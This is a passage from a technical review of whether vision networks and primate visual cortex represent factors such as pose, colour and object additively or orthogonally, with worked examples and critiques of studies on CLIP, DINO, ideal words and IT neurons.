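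By fc6 this difference between the classes has largely disappeared, and mirror-image views lie close together for chairs too. The plots for position in the picture show the same thing. When mirror-image views are this close, the path of the viewpoint vectors over a full turn folds back on itself, so its two halves nearly coincide.

Farzmahdi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* how training can make units respond in nearly the same way to a picture and its mirror image. A network that learns to tell symmetric objects apart develops intermediate layers in which mirroring the picture mirrors the pattern of responses. A later unit that pools responses from a large part of the picture then gives nearly the same output for both versions. The researchers also point to neurons with this behaviour in a face-selective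 area of the macaque brain.

Folding does not reduce additivity within a class. If the network gives left and right views the same vector, those views have the same factor vector, and it becomes harder to tell from the representation which way the object faces. But no single set of viewpoint vectors could fit both chairs and cars in pool5, where a half-turn from left-facing to right-facing moves the representation a long way for a chair and only a little for a car. The residuals above do not include this interaction between class and viewpoint, because Aubry and Russell fitted each class separately.

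### Invariance and factorization

Later work on brains and networks approached the subject through orthogonality. The ventral stream is the chain of primate brain areas that supports object recognition. Area V4 lies partway along it, and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is near its end. In *IT Cortex Contains a General-Purpose Visual Object Representation*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that IT activity carries readable information about many properties of an object besides its identity. An area that only had to recognise objects could have discarded that information.

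Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish two ways to keep such properties from interfering with recognition. A representation is invariant to pose if it hardly changes when the object turns. It is factorized if it does change, but along different directions from changes in other properties. If pose moves the representation along the directions that distinguish one object from another, pose and identity are entangled.

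They measure both on the same set of pictures. For pose, take 100 scenes and make ten versions of each that differ only in the object's pose. Let V(pose) be the variance among the ten vectors of a scene, averaged over the scenes, and V(all) the variance over all pictures and all the factors. Then

invariance = 1 − V(pose) / V(all)

For factorization, average the ten vectors of each scene, which removes most of the effect of pose. Principal component analysis of the 100 averages gives the directions along which the scenes differ for other reasons, and Lindsey and Issa keep enough components to cover 90 per cent of that variance. Let V(pose, inside) be the part of V(pose) that lies within the space these components span. Then

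factorization = 1 − V(pose, inside) / V(pose)

If pose causes a variance of 10, of which 2 lies inside this space, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the changes caused by pose are at right angles to those caused by the other factors. Because the 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, they also computed a version without one, which compares the two patterns of covariance directly. It led to the same main findings.

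### Recordings from macaques

Lindsey and Issa first applied the scores to existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, made while macaques looked at pictures of 64 objects in varying poses and on varying backgrounds. Both invariance and factorization increased from V4 to IT. The factorization of identity was also higher than in a control with shuffled identity labels, so the number of dimensions in the recordings alone does not explain it.

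To find out whether factorization mattered for recognition, they altered the recorded data. They took the average response to each object and rotated these averages, so that the objects now differed along the directions in which pose and background caused the most variation. Each response kept its deviation from the average of its own object:

new response = rotated average + (response − average)

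Variance between objects, variance within objects, and invariance all stayed the same, but a decoder was much worse at identifying the object in both V4 and IT.

For example, suppose that object A has the average response (0, 1), object B has (0, −1), and pose adds 3 to the first number or subtracts 3 from it. The sign of the second number always identifies the object. The rotation changes A's average to (1, 0) and B's to (−1, 0) but leaves the effect of pose unchanged. The first number is then 4 or −2 for A and 2 or −4 for B. The two objects' responses alternate along a line, so no single threshold separates them.

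The example is an exact sum both before and after the rotation. More generally, the rotation changes the direction of the object vectors but not their length or the deviations around them, so on a grid with the same poses for every object, R² would be exactly the same before and after. The test shows that the angle between the factors is useful, but it doesn't measure whether they add.

### Comparing networks with brains

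Lindsey and Issa could make as many pictures as they needed to test networks. They pasted objects onto natural backgrounds to make 100 scenes, then made ten versions of each scene for each of four factors, 4,000 pictures in all. To vary the background, they chose new ones at random. To vary pose, they rotated the object by up to 90 degrees about all three axes and changed its position and size. To vary camera viewpoint, they took crops covering 20 to 100 per cent of the picture, and to vary lighting, they shifted the picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

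Cropping a picture and changing its overall brightness are much simpler than the changes Aubry and Russell made. Cropping does not reveal another side of an object, and changing the overall brightness does not move a shadow, so the two studies' results for "lighting" concern different things. Cropping and brightness changes are also standard ways of altering pictures during training. SimCLR and MoCo, two of the networks in the comparison, learn by giving similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture.

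The comparison covered many networks, including object classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet and others trained without labels. The final layers of the trained networks consistently had higher factorization than that of an untrained ResNet-50 for all four factors. Training usually raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered it for pose and camera viewpoint. This is consistent with the finding that viewpoint loses importance towards the output, because Aubry and Russell compared successive layers of a trained network, while Lindsey and Issa compared final layers with and without training.

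They then tested whether more factorized networks also resembled brains more closely. They used 12 existing datasets, six from macaques and six from humans. For each species, two datasets covered V4, two covered IT or the corresponding human areas, and two measured how well the subjects recognised particular pictures. To compare a network with a brain area, they used linear regression to predict the response of each neuron, or each small volume in a brain scan, from the network's representation.

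Networks with higher factorization tended to predict the data better across the 12 datasets. Invariance to background and lighting was also correlated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and camera viewpoint was not, and in some cases the correlation was negative. This suggests, as far as a comparison of networks can, that the higher visual areas retain pose and viewpoint and represent them separately from identity. Lindsey and Issa found a similar pattern when they used only ResNet-50 networks, and when they measured factorization of pose and viewpoint on natural films.

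Better classifiers also tend to predict brain data better, but factorization carried information beyond classification accuracy. Adding it to accuracy improved predictions of which networks would match the brain, on networks left out of the fit. Adding the number of dimensions a representation uses did not bring the same improvement for neural and brain-scan data. Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that these results are correlational and suggest training networks directly for factorization to see whether the match to brains improves.

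### Why a high factorization score does not show that factors add

In the earlier toy network with the vectors (s, t, s × t), s stands for colour and t for category. Averaging over colour leaves (0, t, 0), so the category averages differ only in the second number. Changing the colour affects only the first and third numbers, so the factorization score for colour is a perfect 1. The score for category is also 1, even though the sum of the factor vectors misses a third of the variance.

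The score misses the interaction because it depends on averages over the factor under study. In the toy network, the third number is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero and is not part of the space in which colour should cause no change. The score also ignores which value is which. Computing it requires ten poses of each object, but the formula does not compare the change from the first pose to the second in one object with the same change in another, and additivity is the claim that those changes are equal. Lindsey and Issa also note that the score does not require the movements to be parallel, or to follow any particular shape within their own directions.

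In high dimensions, even random vectors can get a high factorization score. Suppose that each of 1,000 pictures, ten versions of 100 scenes, had an unrelated random vector of 2,048 numbers, the size of the last hidden layer in ResNet-50. The averages of the 100 scenes would span at most 99 dimensions, so less than 5 per cent of the variance from a random change would lie in those dimensions, and factorization would exceed 0.95. Yet the best-fitting sum would explain only about 11 per cent of the variance. Lindsey and Issa note that factorization rises with dimensionality, so their comparisons with shuffled data and an untrained network are more informative than the scores themselves.

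Conversely, in the earlier example where shape and colour vary along the same line, the factors add exactly and the factorization score is 0.

### Sums and products in single neurons

Recordings from IT can also test additivity directly. If the factors add in the whole representation, they must add in every neuron, so each neuron can be checked separately. Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, did this in two macaques. Their first experiment used ten objects, each shown in nine versions that varied in size, position, rotation in the picture, and viewpoint. For each neuron, they compared two predictions of the firing rate, one that adds a number for the object to a number for the version, and one that multiplies them.

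Two factors interact if their effects multiply. For example, if doubling an object's size multiplies a neuron's response by 1.5, the response to a cup rises by 5 spikes per second, from 10 to 15, while the response to a lamp rises by 10, from 20 to 30.

The product fitted slightly better than the sum. Ratan Murty and Arun divided the correlation between predicted and observed responses by the neuron's reliability. In the first experiment, this gave an average of 1.10 for the product and 1.08 for the sum. Values above 1 came mostly from unreliable neurons. Across four experiments, the errors of the two predictions differed significantly in only 46 of 307 neurons, and the product had the smaller error in 38 of those. The predictions are hard to distinguish because sums and products of moderately varying numbers are strongly correlated. For 100 pairs of random numbers around ten, the correlation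 between the sums and products was 0.98.

Small differences in single neurons can still matter for a whole population. In simulations based on the recorded neurons, a linear decoder identified the object 96 per cent of the time if the neurons multiplied the effects of the factors, and 87 per cent if they added them. For size, position and the other attributes, the figures were 65 and 52 per cent. Adding the effects therefore does not always make factors easiest to read out, at least when the responses are noisy.

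The result also depended on aligning the objects. For rotations in depth, most objects had one view that hid most of their features, and Ratan Murty and Arun measured angles from that view. They added two objects that each had two such views, and the product did not fit these. As with cars and chairs, a viewpoint of 30 degrees can be a common factor only if it means something similar for each object.

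Ratan Murty and Arun tested the units of a convolutional classifier with the same pictures. The sum predicted the units' responses better than the product did, the reverse of the result for IT neurons. Both predictions improved from layer to layer. In a fifth experiment, which used objects with a part at each end of a stem, the sum was also better for IT neurons. Adding a term for the left part and a term for the right part fitted the responses of 144 neurons better than multiplying them. They suggest that neurons multiply signals that the brain needs to decode separately, such as identity and size, and add those that it has to combine into a whole.

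## How well does the sum describe current vision models?

In most of Aubry and Russell's tests, the sum did not explain between a fifth and a half of the variance. Newer models have different architectures and are trained on far more pictures, often with captions, so the old figures may not apply to them. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues tested 28 pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, ranging from a DINO model with 22 million weights to a CLIP model with 3.6 billion.

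Three of the four image collections contain every combination of their factors exactly once. dSprites has 180,000 images of simple shapes. PUG-Animal has 39,168 realistic renderings, which combine 68 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes and 3 surface textures. MPI3D has 64,800 real photographs of single objects. Its seven factors are object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, and the object's position along a horizontal and a vertical axis. The fourth collection, ImageNet-AO, consists of photographs labelled with adjective-noun pairs, and it needs separate treatment because many combinations are missing.

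### How much of the representation adds up

The score is the projected and whitened R², which covers only the part of a representation that linear readouts use and weights every direction in that part equally. Pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on the three grids, and an untrained CLIP model scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Every pretrained model scored higher than the untrained one on each grid, and scores differed little among the pretrained models. Unrelated random vectors would score below 0.004 on any of these grids, so chance does not explain these scores.

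A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because a whitened R² averages over directions, giving each equal weight. Suppose the readouts use 40 directions, the factors add perfectly in 20 of them, and the other 20 contain only interactions. The whitened score is 0.5 however small the interactions are. If each interaction direction had a hundredth of the variance of an additive one, the ordinary R² would be 0.99. Something similar may well happen in dSprites, where the readouts can span up to 49 dimensions but most factors need only one or two. The scores therefore can't be compared with Aubry and Russell's percentages, and they don't measure how far a typical picture lies from its predicted position.

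Uselis and colleagues also examined the residuals of one CLIP and one SigLIP model. The residual variance was spread over many directions, with none dominant, and they concluded that the residual has no particular structure. That conclusion is too strong. Whitening gives every direction a total variance of 1, so no direction can hold more than 1 unit of residual variance, and a model with a score of 0.5 must have residual variance in at least half of the directions. Also, each combination of factor values has exactly one picture, so the whole residual is interaction between the listed factors.

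The fit on individual images suggests where the interactions come from. For a SigLIP model on PUG-Animal, the sum fit best in clean scenes where the animal, its size and its texture were easy to make out. An animal that blends into one background but stands out against another would cause this kind of interaction.

### Angles and dimensions

Uselis and colleagues tested orthogonality by averaging the absolute cosine of the angle between every factor vector of one factor and every factor vector of another. An average of 0 means that every pair is at right angles, and 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line. They used the full representation for this test, so the result doesn't depend on any readout.

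Across factors, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained models (83 to 85 degrees) and 0.32 for the untrained encoder (about 71 degrees). So training brings the factors much closer to right angles, but they still overlap more than random directions in 768 dimensions, which average about 0.03.

Within a factor, the average was 0.53 to 0.55. This average indicates how many dimensions the factor takes up, and orthogonality does not limit it. For ten values, it would be 1 if they lay on a straight line, about 0.6 if they were evenly spaced around a circle, and 0.11 if they were spread out as widely as possible.

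A direct count of dimensions is consistent with this. Uselis and colleagues counted the principal components needed to cover 95 per cent of the variance among a factor's vectors. In a large CLIP model, the six sizes in dSprites needed one component, and the ten values of the vertical axis in MPI3D needed four. Factors with a natural order rarely needed more than four and often needed two or fewer. Animals and backgrounds needed many more, perhaps because each of these factors combines several simpler properties, as "style" did in Aubry and Russell's chairs. For each factor in PUG-Animal, the first few components covered nearly the same share of variance in CLIP and SigLIP models, although different teams had trained the models on different pictures.

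### Do more additive models generalize better?

If a network represents blue and chairs in the same way in every combination, a readout trained without blue chairs should still recognise one. Uselis and colleagues trained one linear readout per factor on 10 per cent of the combinations, tested it on combinations left out of training, and averaged the accuracy over all factors.

On all three grids, models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations, and the untrained model scored lowest on both measures. The relationship held when the readouts were trained on anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the combinations, though it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D once most models were close to perfect accuracy. It also held when CLIP's text vectors for phrases such as "a picture of a large object" replaced the trained readouts. This test used PUG-Animal, which was released after the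 CLIP models and contains many combinations that are unlikely to occur in captions, such as an animal with the texture of asphalt.

The correlation makes R² useful for comparing models, but it does not show that additivity causes the better accuracy. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could improve both measures. Both measures also depend on the same readouts, since R² covers only the space that the readouts' weights span. Noisy weights would lower the accuracy and also bring irrelevant directions into the R². Establishing causation would require making one model more or less additive without changing anything else about it.

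The correlation also does not extend to single pictures. In ImageNet-AO, a SigLIP model misclassified some photographs that the sum fitted well and correctly classified some that the sum fitted badly.

Uselis and colleagues ran an experiment without pictures, which is closer to a controlled test of what the training objective contributes. They gave each combination of factor values a random vector of 3 to 32 numbers, then adjusted the vectors and the readouts together until the readouts gave the right answers. They used up to ten factors with up to 96 values each. In most settings, the final vectors had an R² of 0.7 or more, and the factors came closer to right angles as their number grew. Because the experiment had no pictures and no architecture, neither can have caused this result. But the training included the vectors for all the sampled combinations, so the experiment provides no evidence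 about unseen ones.

### More pictures or more combinations?

A year earlier, Uselis and colleagues had trained networks from scratch to find out which training data lead to additive representations. Each experiment labelled two factors, such as a handwritten digit and its colour. Each factor had n values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to identify both factors and tested it on the remaining combinations. They always picked the training stage with the best test accuracy, so their figures are optimistic.

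With three values per factor and two combinations per value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. Accuracy for digits fell by about 78 per cent, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This could happen if the network partly relied on colour, because each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits, and a network that relies on colour would never choose the third. Accuracy fell much less for other factors, such as the orientation of abstract shapes, where it fell by only 3 per cent.

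Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. However, this test was unfair because it used only one combination per value. Every red object might be a cube and every cube red, for example, and no number of such pictures can show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. The MPI3D photographs provide better evidence, because each value appeared in two combinations, and more pictures still did not help.

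Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, even when the number of pictures stayed the same. In one comparison, two networks were each trained on 60,000 coloured digits. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 66 per cent when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours, and 95 per cent when it appeared in eight.

Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as the share of combinations in the training data grows:

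| Share of combinations seen | Readout trained on all combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 per cent | Below 80 per cent | Near chance | Factors entangled |
| About 25 to 75 per cent | About 100 per cent | 60 to 80 per cent | Starting to emerge |
| Over 75 per cent | About 100 per cent | Above 90 per cent on most collections | R² above 0.8, factors nearly orthogonal |

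The middle row shows that in real networks, factors can be readable without the representations being additive. All the information about both factors is present, and a readout trained on every combination recovers it. A readout trained on only some combinations fails on many of the others, because their representations can't be predicted from those in the training set.

These experiments show that a greater variety of combinations makes representations more additive and improves accuracy on new combinations. The two improve together, as in the pretrained models, so variety could still be improving accuracy in some way other than by making representations more additive.

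The finding is discouraging for models that learn from the web. Uselis and colleagues counted nouns and adjectives in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures, and found that most of the possible pairs never occurred. Even common words such as "melted" and "apple" rarely or never appeared together. A larger collection mostly adds more examples of the common pairs.

### Pretrained models under an assumed sum

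Uselis and colleagues had proved that two combinations per value can be enough if the factors add exactly. To test four pretrained models, they assumed that the factors did add exactly, recovered the factor vectors, and used them to classify pictures of all the combinations they had held back.

No model was perfect, but the best one exceeded 90 per cent on at least one factor in every collection. All four models recognised the background in PUG-Animal with over 90 per cent accuracy. CLIP was best at colours, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, was best at shape, size, orientation and the kind of animal. On the MPI3D photographs, all the models were nearly perfect at colour and worse at shape.

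So the usefulness of the assumption depends on the factor and the model. Widely separated colours would tolerate larger errors in the predicted vectors than similar shapes, so colour is not necessarily more additive than shape.

Some of the models' difficulty comes from the readouts. On a collection of abstract shapes, the researchers trained readouts on 93 per cent of the combinations and tested them on the rest. With the large DINOv2 model, a linear readout was right 86 per cent of the time and a small neural network readout 95 per cent. For CLIP, the figures were 76 and 84 per cent. A nonlinear readout can therefore use information about the factors that a linear one misses, even when both are trained on nearly every combination.

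### Averaged text vectors

Much of the early enthusiasm for sums in CLIP came from captions rather than pictures. In 2023, Trager and colleagues built "ideal words" from CLIP's text vectors. The ideal word for "banana" is the average vector of all captions of the form "an image of a [attribute] banana", and the ideal word for "sliced" is the average vector of all captions of the form "an image of a sliced [object]". They then classified photographs from MIT-States, which has 115 attributes and 245 objects, and UT-Zappos, which has 16 materials and 12 types of shoe. They compared three ways of representing the labels: a full caption for every pair, separate captions for the attribute and the object, and ideal words. The table shows the percentage of photographs each method labeled correctly.

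| Collection | Labels | Pair | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
| | Separate captions | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| | Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 |
| UT-Zappos | Full captions | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| | Separate captions | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| | Ideal words | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

On MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than 28,175 full captions. This difference shows that the caption vectors are not exact sums. If they were, the ideal words would give every pair the same score as its full caption. The ideal words leave out the residual, which evidently hurt performance on MIT-States but helped to find the right pair on UT-Zappos.

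The same reasoning applies to Trager and colleagues' experiments on bias. In the Waterbirds collection, a classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, but many classifiers rely on the background instead. Trager and colleagues put phrases such as "this is a picture of a forest" or "this is a picture of a beach" before the name of each class and averaged the resulting vectors. Accuracy in the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, rose from 45.3 to 64.6 per cent. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the misleading factor was gender. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 72.8 to 83.9 per cent, and the gap between the worst group and the average shrank from 14.9 to 1.6 points. A more elaborate method that others had designed for the purpose left a gap of 10.1 points on CelebA but did better than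 the ideal words on Waterbirds.

To choose between two classes, CLIP uses only the difference between their text vectors. If each text vector were exactly the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, that difference would be the same with "forest", "beach" or no background, and averaging over backgrounds would change nothing. The improvement therefore comes from averaging out interactions between bird and background. This makes ideal words useful, but it is not evidence that CLIP's text vectors are sums.

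Trager and colleagues combined text and image vectors to search for a photograph of one particular shirt from a description such as "a person wearing the shirt sitting on a couch". They took the text vector for an ordinary shirt, subtracted the average image vector of all shirts and added the average image vector of five photographs of the shirt in question. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the correct photograph, so a method that always ranked it first would score 100 per cent. Their method averaged 37.0 per cent, or 22.1 per cent without the subtraction. A method that trains a new word for each item averaged 28.4 per cent. This suggests that the difference between shirts in general and one particular shirt is similar in image vectors and text vectors, even though the two kinds of vector occupy different regions of the space.

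The sum also fails for captions where one would expect it to fail. The fit was measurably worse for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". When the researchers gave an image generator "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green", but the sum of the ideal words produced a house painted green.

Training doesn't always increase additivity in text, either. In *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024), Trager, Achille and colleagues give an example in which text vectors were roughly additive at the start of training but lost this structure as training went on.

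### Adding image vectors on a curved surface

A caption mentions only a few factors, while a photograph of a sliced banana also shows a plate, a table and a certain light. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of ideal words to image vectors despite this noise. Vaish and colleagues describe the method in detail.

The method begins with the point μ on CLIP's sphere of unit-length vectors that has the smallest average squared distance to all the image vectors, measured along the surface. It then turns each image vector z into an arrow t in the flat space that touches the sphere at μ. The arrow points towards z, and its length is the angle θ between μ and z:

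t = θ (z − cos θ · μ) / |z − cos θ · μ|

The factor vector for "sliced" is the average of the arrows of all the photographs of sliced things, weighted by how well each photograph matches its caption. Adding the arrows for "sliced" and "banana" gives an arrow for the pair, and a second formula takes it back to the sphere:

z = cos |t| · μ + sin |t| · t / |t|

This matters more when the vectors are farther apart. Let μ be (0, 0, 1), and suppose an attribute moves the vector by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) in one direction and an object moves it by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) at right angles to that. Adding the two displacements to μ by ordinary addition gives a vector of length 1.004, which is almost on the unit sphere. With angles of 0.9 and 1.2 radians (about 52 and 69 degrees), the length is 1.22 and the error is substantial.

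Vaish and colleagues extended the method to models with other geometries. DINOv2 places its vectors in ordinary flat space, where the method reduces to subtracting the mean and averaging. MERU and HyCoCLIP, which are related to CLIP, use hyperbolic space, where room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

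The next table shows how often each method found the right pair among all 28,175 candidates, as a percentage of the MIT-States photographs with unseen pairs. The "Sum" method adds the two arrows and compares the photograph with the result. The "Separate" method compares the photograph with each arrow and adds the two scores.

| Model | Space | Caption of the pair | Sum | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
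| CLIP, large | Sphere | 8.0 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| DINOv2, large | Flat | 2.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| CLIP, base | Sphere | 4.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| MERU, base | Hyperbolic | 4.4 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | Hyperbolic | 4.7 | 3.7 | 8.8 |

The sum did better than the caption in CLIP and DINOv2 but worse in the hyperbolic models. The three base models share an architecture and a training set, so the difference probably has to do with the shape of the space. Separate comparison did best in every case. The gap was wide on Clothing16K, a collection of clothing pictures, where the large CLIP model found 95.4 per cent of the unseen pairs with separate comparison and 63.8 per cent with sums.

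The two methods could give different answers even for perfectly additive vectors. The separate method scales the attribute and object vectors to the same length before comparing them, so both count equally, whereas in a sum the longer vector counts for more. The gap between the methods therefore doesn't measure how far attribute and object fail to add.

UT-Zappos is an exception here too: sums do better than separate comparison for all five models. Its photographs resemble one another, and many materials occur only with certain shoes. Vaish and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety was the cause, so they whitened the vectors to spread them out. Separate comparison then improved in most cases, and a variant that takes its averages directly on the curved surface matched or outperformed the sums. They call this causal evidence that variety matters, but whitening also changes the relative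 weight of every direction, so it does not isolate the effect of variety.

They also repeated the Waterbirds test with vectors averaged from photographs, using only the object vectors to name the bird. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 48.8 to 85.7 per cent for the large CLIP model. For HyCoCLIP it rose from 20.3 to 38.3 per cent with averages in the flat space and to 62.6 per cent with averages on the curved surface. The flat approximation evidently loses something in hyperbolic models, although both kinds of average did about equally well on MIT-States. None of these classifiers adds an object vector to an attribute vector, so their success depends on good averages and not on the sum.

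### Why photographs are harder to test

Uselis and colleagues could measure the fit itself on the everyday photographs in ImageNet-AO. They had too few photographs to train readouts, so they used the text vectors for single nouns and adjectives instead. Models with a higher R² were again more accurate, and the untrained model's R² was below 0.1. Random vectors would have an R² of about 0.05, because the fit estimates 160 factor vectors from 3,243 photographs.

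In a large CLIP model, the average cosine between noun vectors and adjective vectors was 0.07, compared with 0.49 in the untrained model. The average was 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives. In this collection, two noun vectors are therefore almost as close to perpendicular, on average, as a noun vector and an adjective vector, as one would expect of 80 categories with no natural order.

The residual in such a collection is much harder to interpret than in a grid, where only the listed factors vary. Each pair has at most six photographs, so it is hard to tell an interaction between "sliced" and "banana" from the effect of a plate that happens to be in the picture. Some of the worst-fitting photographs in ImageNet-AO also appear to be mislabeled, including one of an orangutan labeled "gorilla". And where the text vectors are poor readouts for the pictures, the projection may discard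 directions in which the image vectors encode the factor.

Least squares can find the best factor vectors for the pairs that have photographs, but no one can check its predictions for the pairs that don't. People photograph sliced bread far more often than melted apples, so the missing pairs tend to be rare combinations, and an adjective may well have its most unusual effects on the objects it seldom describes. A good fit on the available pairs could therefore overstate how well the sum works for the missing ones.

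MPI3D also consists of photographs, but it avoids these problems because its makers photographed every combination. They could do this only for a small number of objects in a single set-up.

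## Why would training make factors add?

The way images form gives little reason to expect a sum. The brightness of a point on a matt surface is roughly its reflectance, meaning how strongly it sends light back, multiplied by the light that reaches it. Take a surface whose reflectance is 1 or 2, in arbitrary units, under a light of strength 1 or 3:

| Reflectance | Light | Pixel value | Best sum | Logarithm of pixel value |
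|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 1.79 |

The rule is a pure product, yet the sum explains 3.25 of the total variance of 3.5, or 92.9 per cent. Predicting the last pixel from the other three shows the interaction more clearly, because the sum gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, but the real value is 6.

Taking logarithms turns the product into an exact sum. For example, log 6 = log 2 + log 3. A network's nonlinear layers can approximate a logarithm, so factors that multiply in the image may add in the representation. A logarithm doesn't help with every factor, though. If two lamps light the surface, the pixel value is the sum of their contributions multiplied by the reflectance. Its logarithm separates the reflectance from the total light but no longer separates the lamps from each other. No function of the pixel value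 alone makes the two lamps and the reflectance all add. Viewpoint is harder still, because it changes which surface a pixel shows, as when a chair turns and its back hides its seat.

Some early models of faces therefore multiplied factors. In the bilinear models of Tenenbaum and Freeman, from around 2000, each pixel is a weighted sum of products:

pixel = Σ w(i, j) × a_i × b_j

Here the numbers a might describe the person and the numbers b the pose. Each pixel has its own weights w. With the person fixed, the pixel's value is linear in the pose numbers, and vice versa. A sum of factors is the special case in which one number in each list is always 1 and every product of two varying numbers has a weight of zero.

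Vasilescu and Terzopoulos extended the idea to more than two factors in TensorFaces. Wang, Panagakis and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Modes of Variation in Unlabelled Data*, describe its use on photographs of 28 people from 5 viewpoints, under 4 kinds of lighting and with 3 expressions. The method computes a list of coefficients for each person, viewpoint, lighting and expression, and a "core" array of weights that combines them. The full core has about 13 million numbers, as many as the collection of photographs, so it saves no space unless one drops the less important coefficients. A sum would need only a mean and 40 factor vectors. TensorFaces also needs a labelled photograph of every person in every condition. Wang and colleagues removed that requirement by giving each photograph its own coefficients and fitting these jointly with the weights, but the user still has to state how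 many factors there are.

Products are thus a natural way to describe images, and sums are much more restrictive. There are two main arguments for why a trained network might still learn to add factors. One starts from the probabilities the network models, and the other from what it takes to recognise new combinations of factors.

### Independent factors give additive captions

In a model such as CLIP, the dot product of a caption's vector u(x) and an image's vector v(y) determines how probable the pair is:

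log p(x, y) = u(x) · v(y) + constant

Trager and colleagues proved that the vectors of a grid of captions add if and only if the model treats the factors as conditionally independent given any image. Suppose the model is choosing among four captions for a photograph and assigns a probability of 0.72 to "red chair", 0.18 to "blue chair", 0.08 to "red car" and 0.02 to "blue car". Red is four times as likely as blue whether the object is a chair or a car. Knowing the object would therefore not change the model's estimate of the colour, which means the factors are independent given this photograph.

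The proof is short. For two colours and two objects, independence means that

p(red chair) × p(blue car) = p(blue chair) × p(red car)

where all four probabilities are for the same image y. In the example, both sides are 0.0144. Taking logarithms and inserting the dot products gives

[u(red chair) − u(blue chair) − u(red car) + u(blue car)] · v(y) = 0

The vector in square brackets measures how far the four caption vectors are from forming a parallelogram. If the equation holds for every image, this vector is perpendicular to every image vector. If the image vectors also span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the parallelogram is exact. Conversely, if the parallelogram is exact, the equation holds for every image. The same argument extends to larger grids by taking two values of two factors at a time.

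As with brightness, a logarithm turns a product into a sum, but here the product is of probabilities. The plausibility of the conclusion depends on whether real factors are independent in this sense, and often they are not. Bananas, for example, are usually yellow, while cars come in many colours. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption given an image is proportional to how common the combination it describes is, times how probable the image is given that combination. The first term violates the equation for bananas and cars, so the equation would hold only if the second term cancelled the violation exactly in every image.

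Ambiguous images also make factors dependent. A pixel value of 2.5 could come from a dark surface in strong light or a pale one in weak light. Learning that the light was strong makes the dark surface more likely, so reflectance and light are not independent given the image. The multiplication in the image therefore still leads to an interaction between the factors.

### Two weaker conditions

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is a strict requirement and examine two weaker ones. The weaker of the two requires only that a factor's most likely value be the same whatever the other factors are. If red scores higher than blue for a given photograph both among chairs and among cars, it also scores higher on average over the objects, and the factor vector for "red" reflects that average. Replacing the caption vectors with their best-fitting sums therefore leaves the photograph's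 predicted label unchanged. The caption vectors themselves may still be far from additive, which is one reason classification with averaged captions is poor evidence of additivity.

The other condition is that the entire ranking of a factor's values must be the same whatever the other factors are. If this holds for every possible direction of an image vector, the caption vectors must add. For example, red ranks above blue for chairs when [u(red chair) − u(blue chair)] · v(y) is positive, and for cars when [u(red car) − u(blue car)] · v(y) is positive. The condition requires these two dot products to have the same sign for every v(y), so the two difference vectors must point the same way, though their lengths may differ. The red-blue sides for chairs and cars are therefore parallel. The same reasoning about the ranking of chair and car makes the other two sides parallel, so the four points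 form a parallelogram. The exception is when all four points lie on one line, which Trager and colleagues exclude because colour and object would then not be distinct factors.

Agreement on rankings is a more reasonable assumption than exact independence. But the proof requires rankings to agree for image vectors in every direction, and real photographs occupy only part of the space. Training does not push the model toward consistent rankings in directions where no photograph lies.

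### What the argument implies for image vectors

The theorem above is about captions, but scene factors are properties of images. In their 2024 paper, Trager and colleagues proved a more general version that also covers factors of the input. It concerns the odds between two outputs, such as how much more likely one caption is than another for a given image. An image's vector is a sum of factor vectors if each factor multiplies these odds by its own amount, independently of the other factors. For example, repainting an object from red to blue would have to multiply the odds of "a blue thing" over "a red thing" by the same amount for a chair as for a car, and the same would have to hold for every other pair of captions.

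Some pairs of captions will break this rule. Turning a green banana yellow greatly raises the odds of "a ripe banana" over "an unripe banana", but painting a green car yellow should hardly affect them. A model that gets this right cannot represent colour and object as an exact sum.

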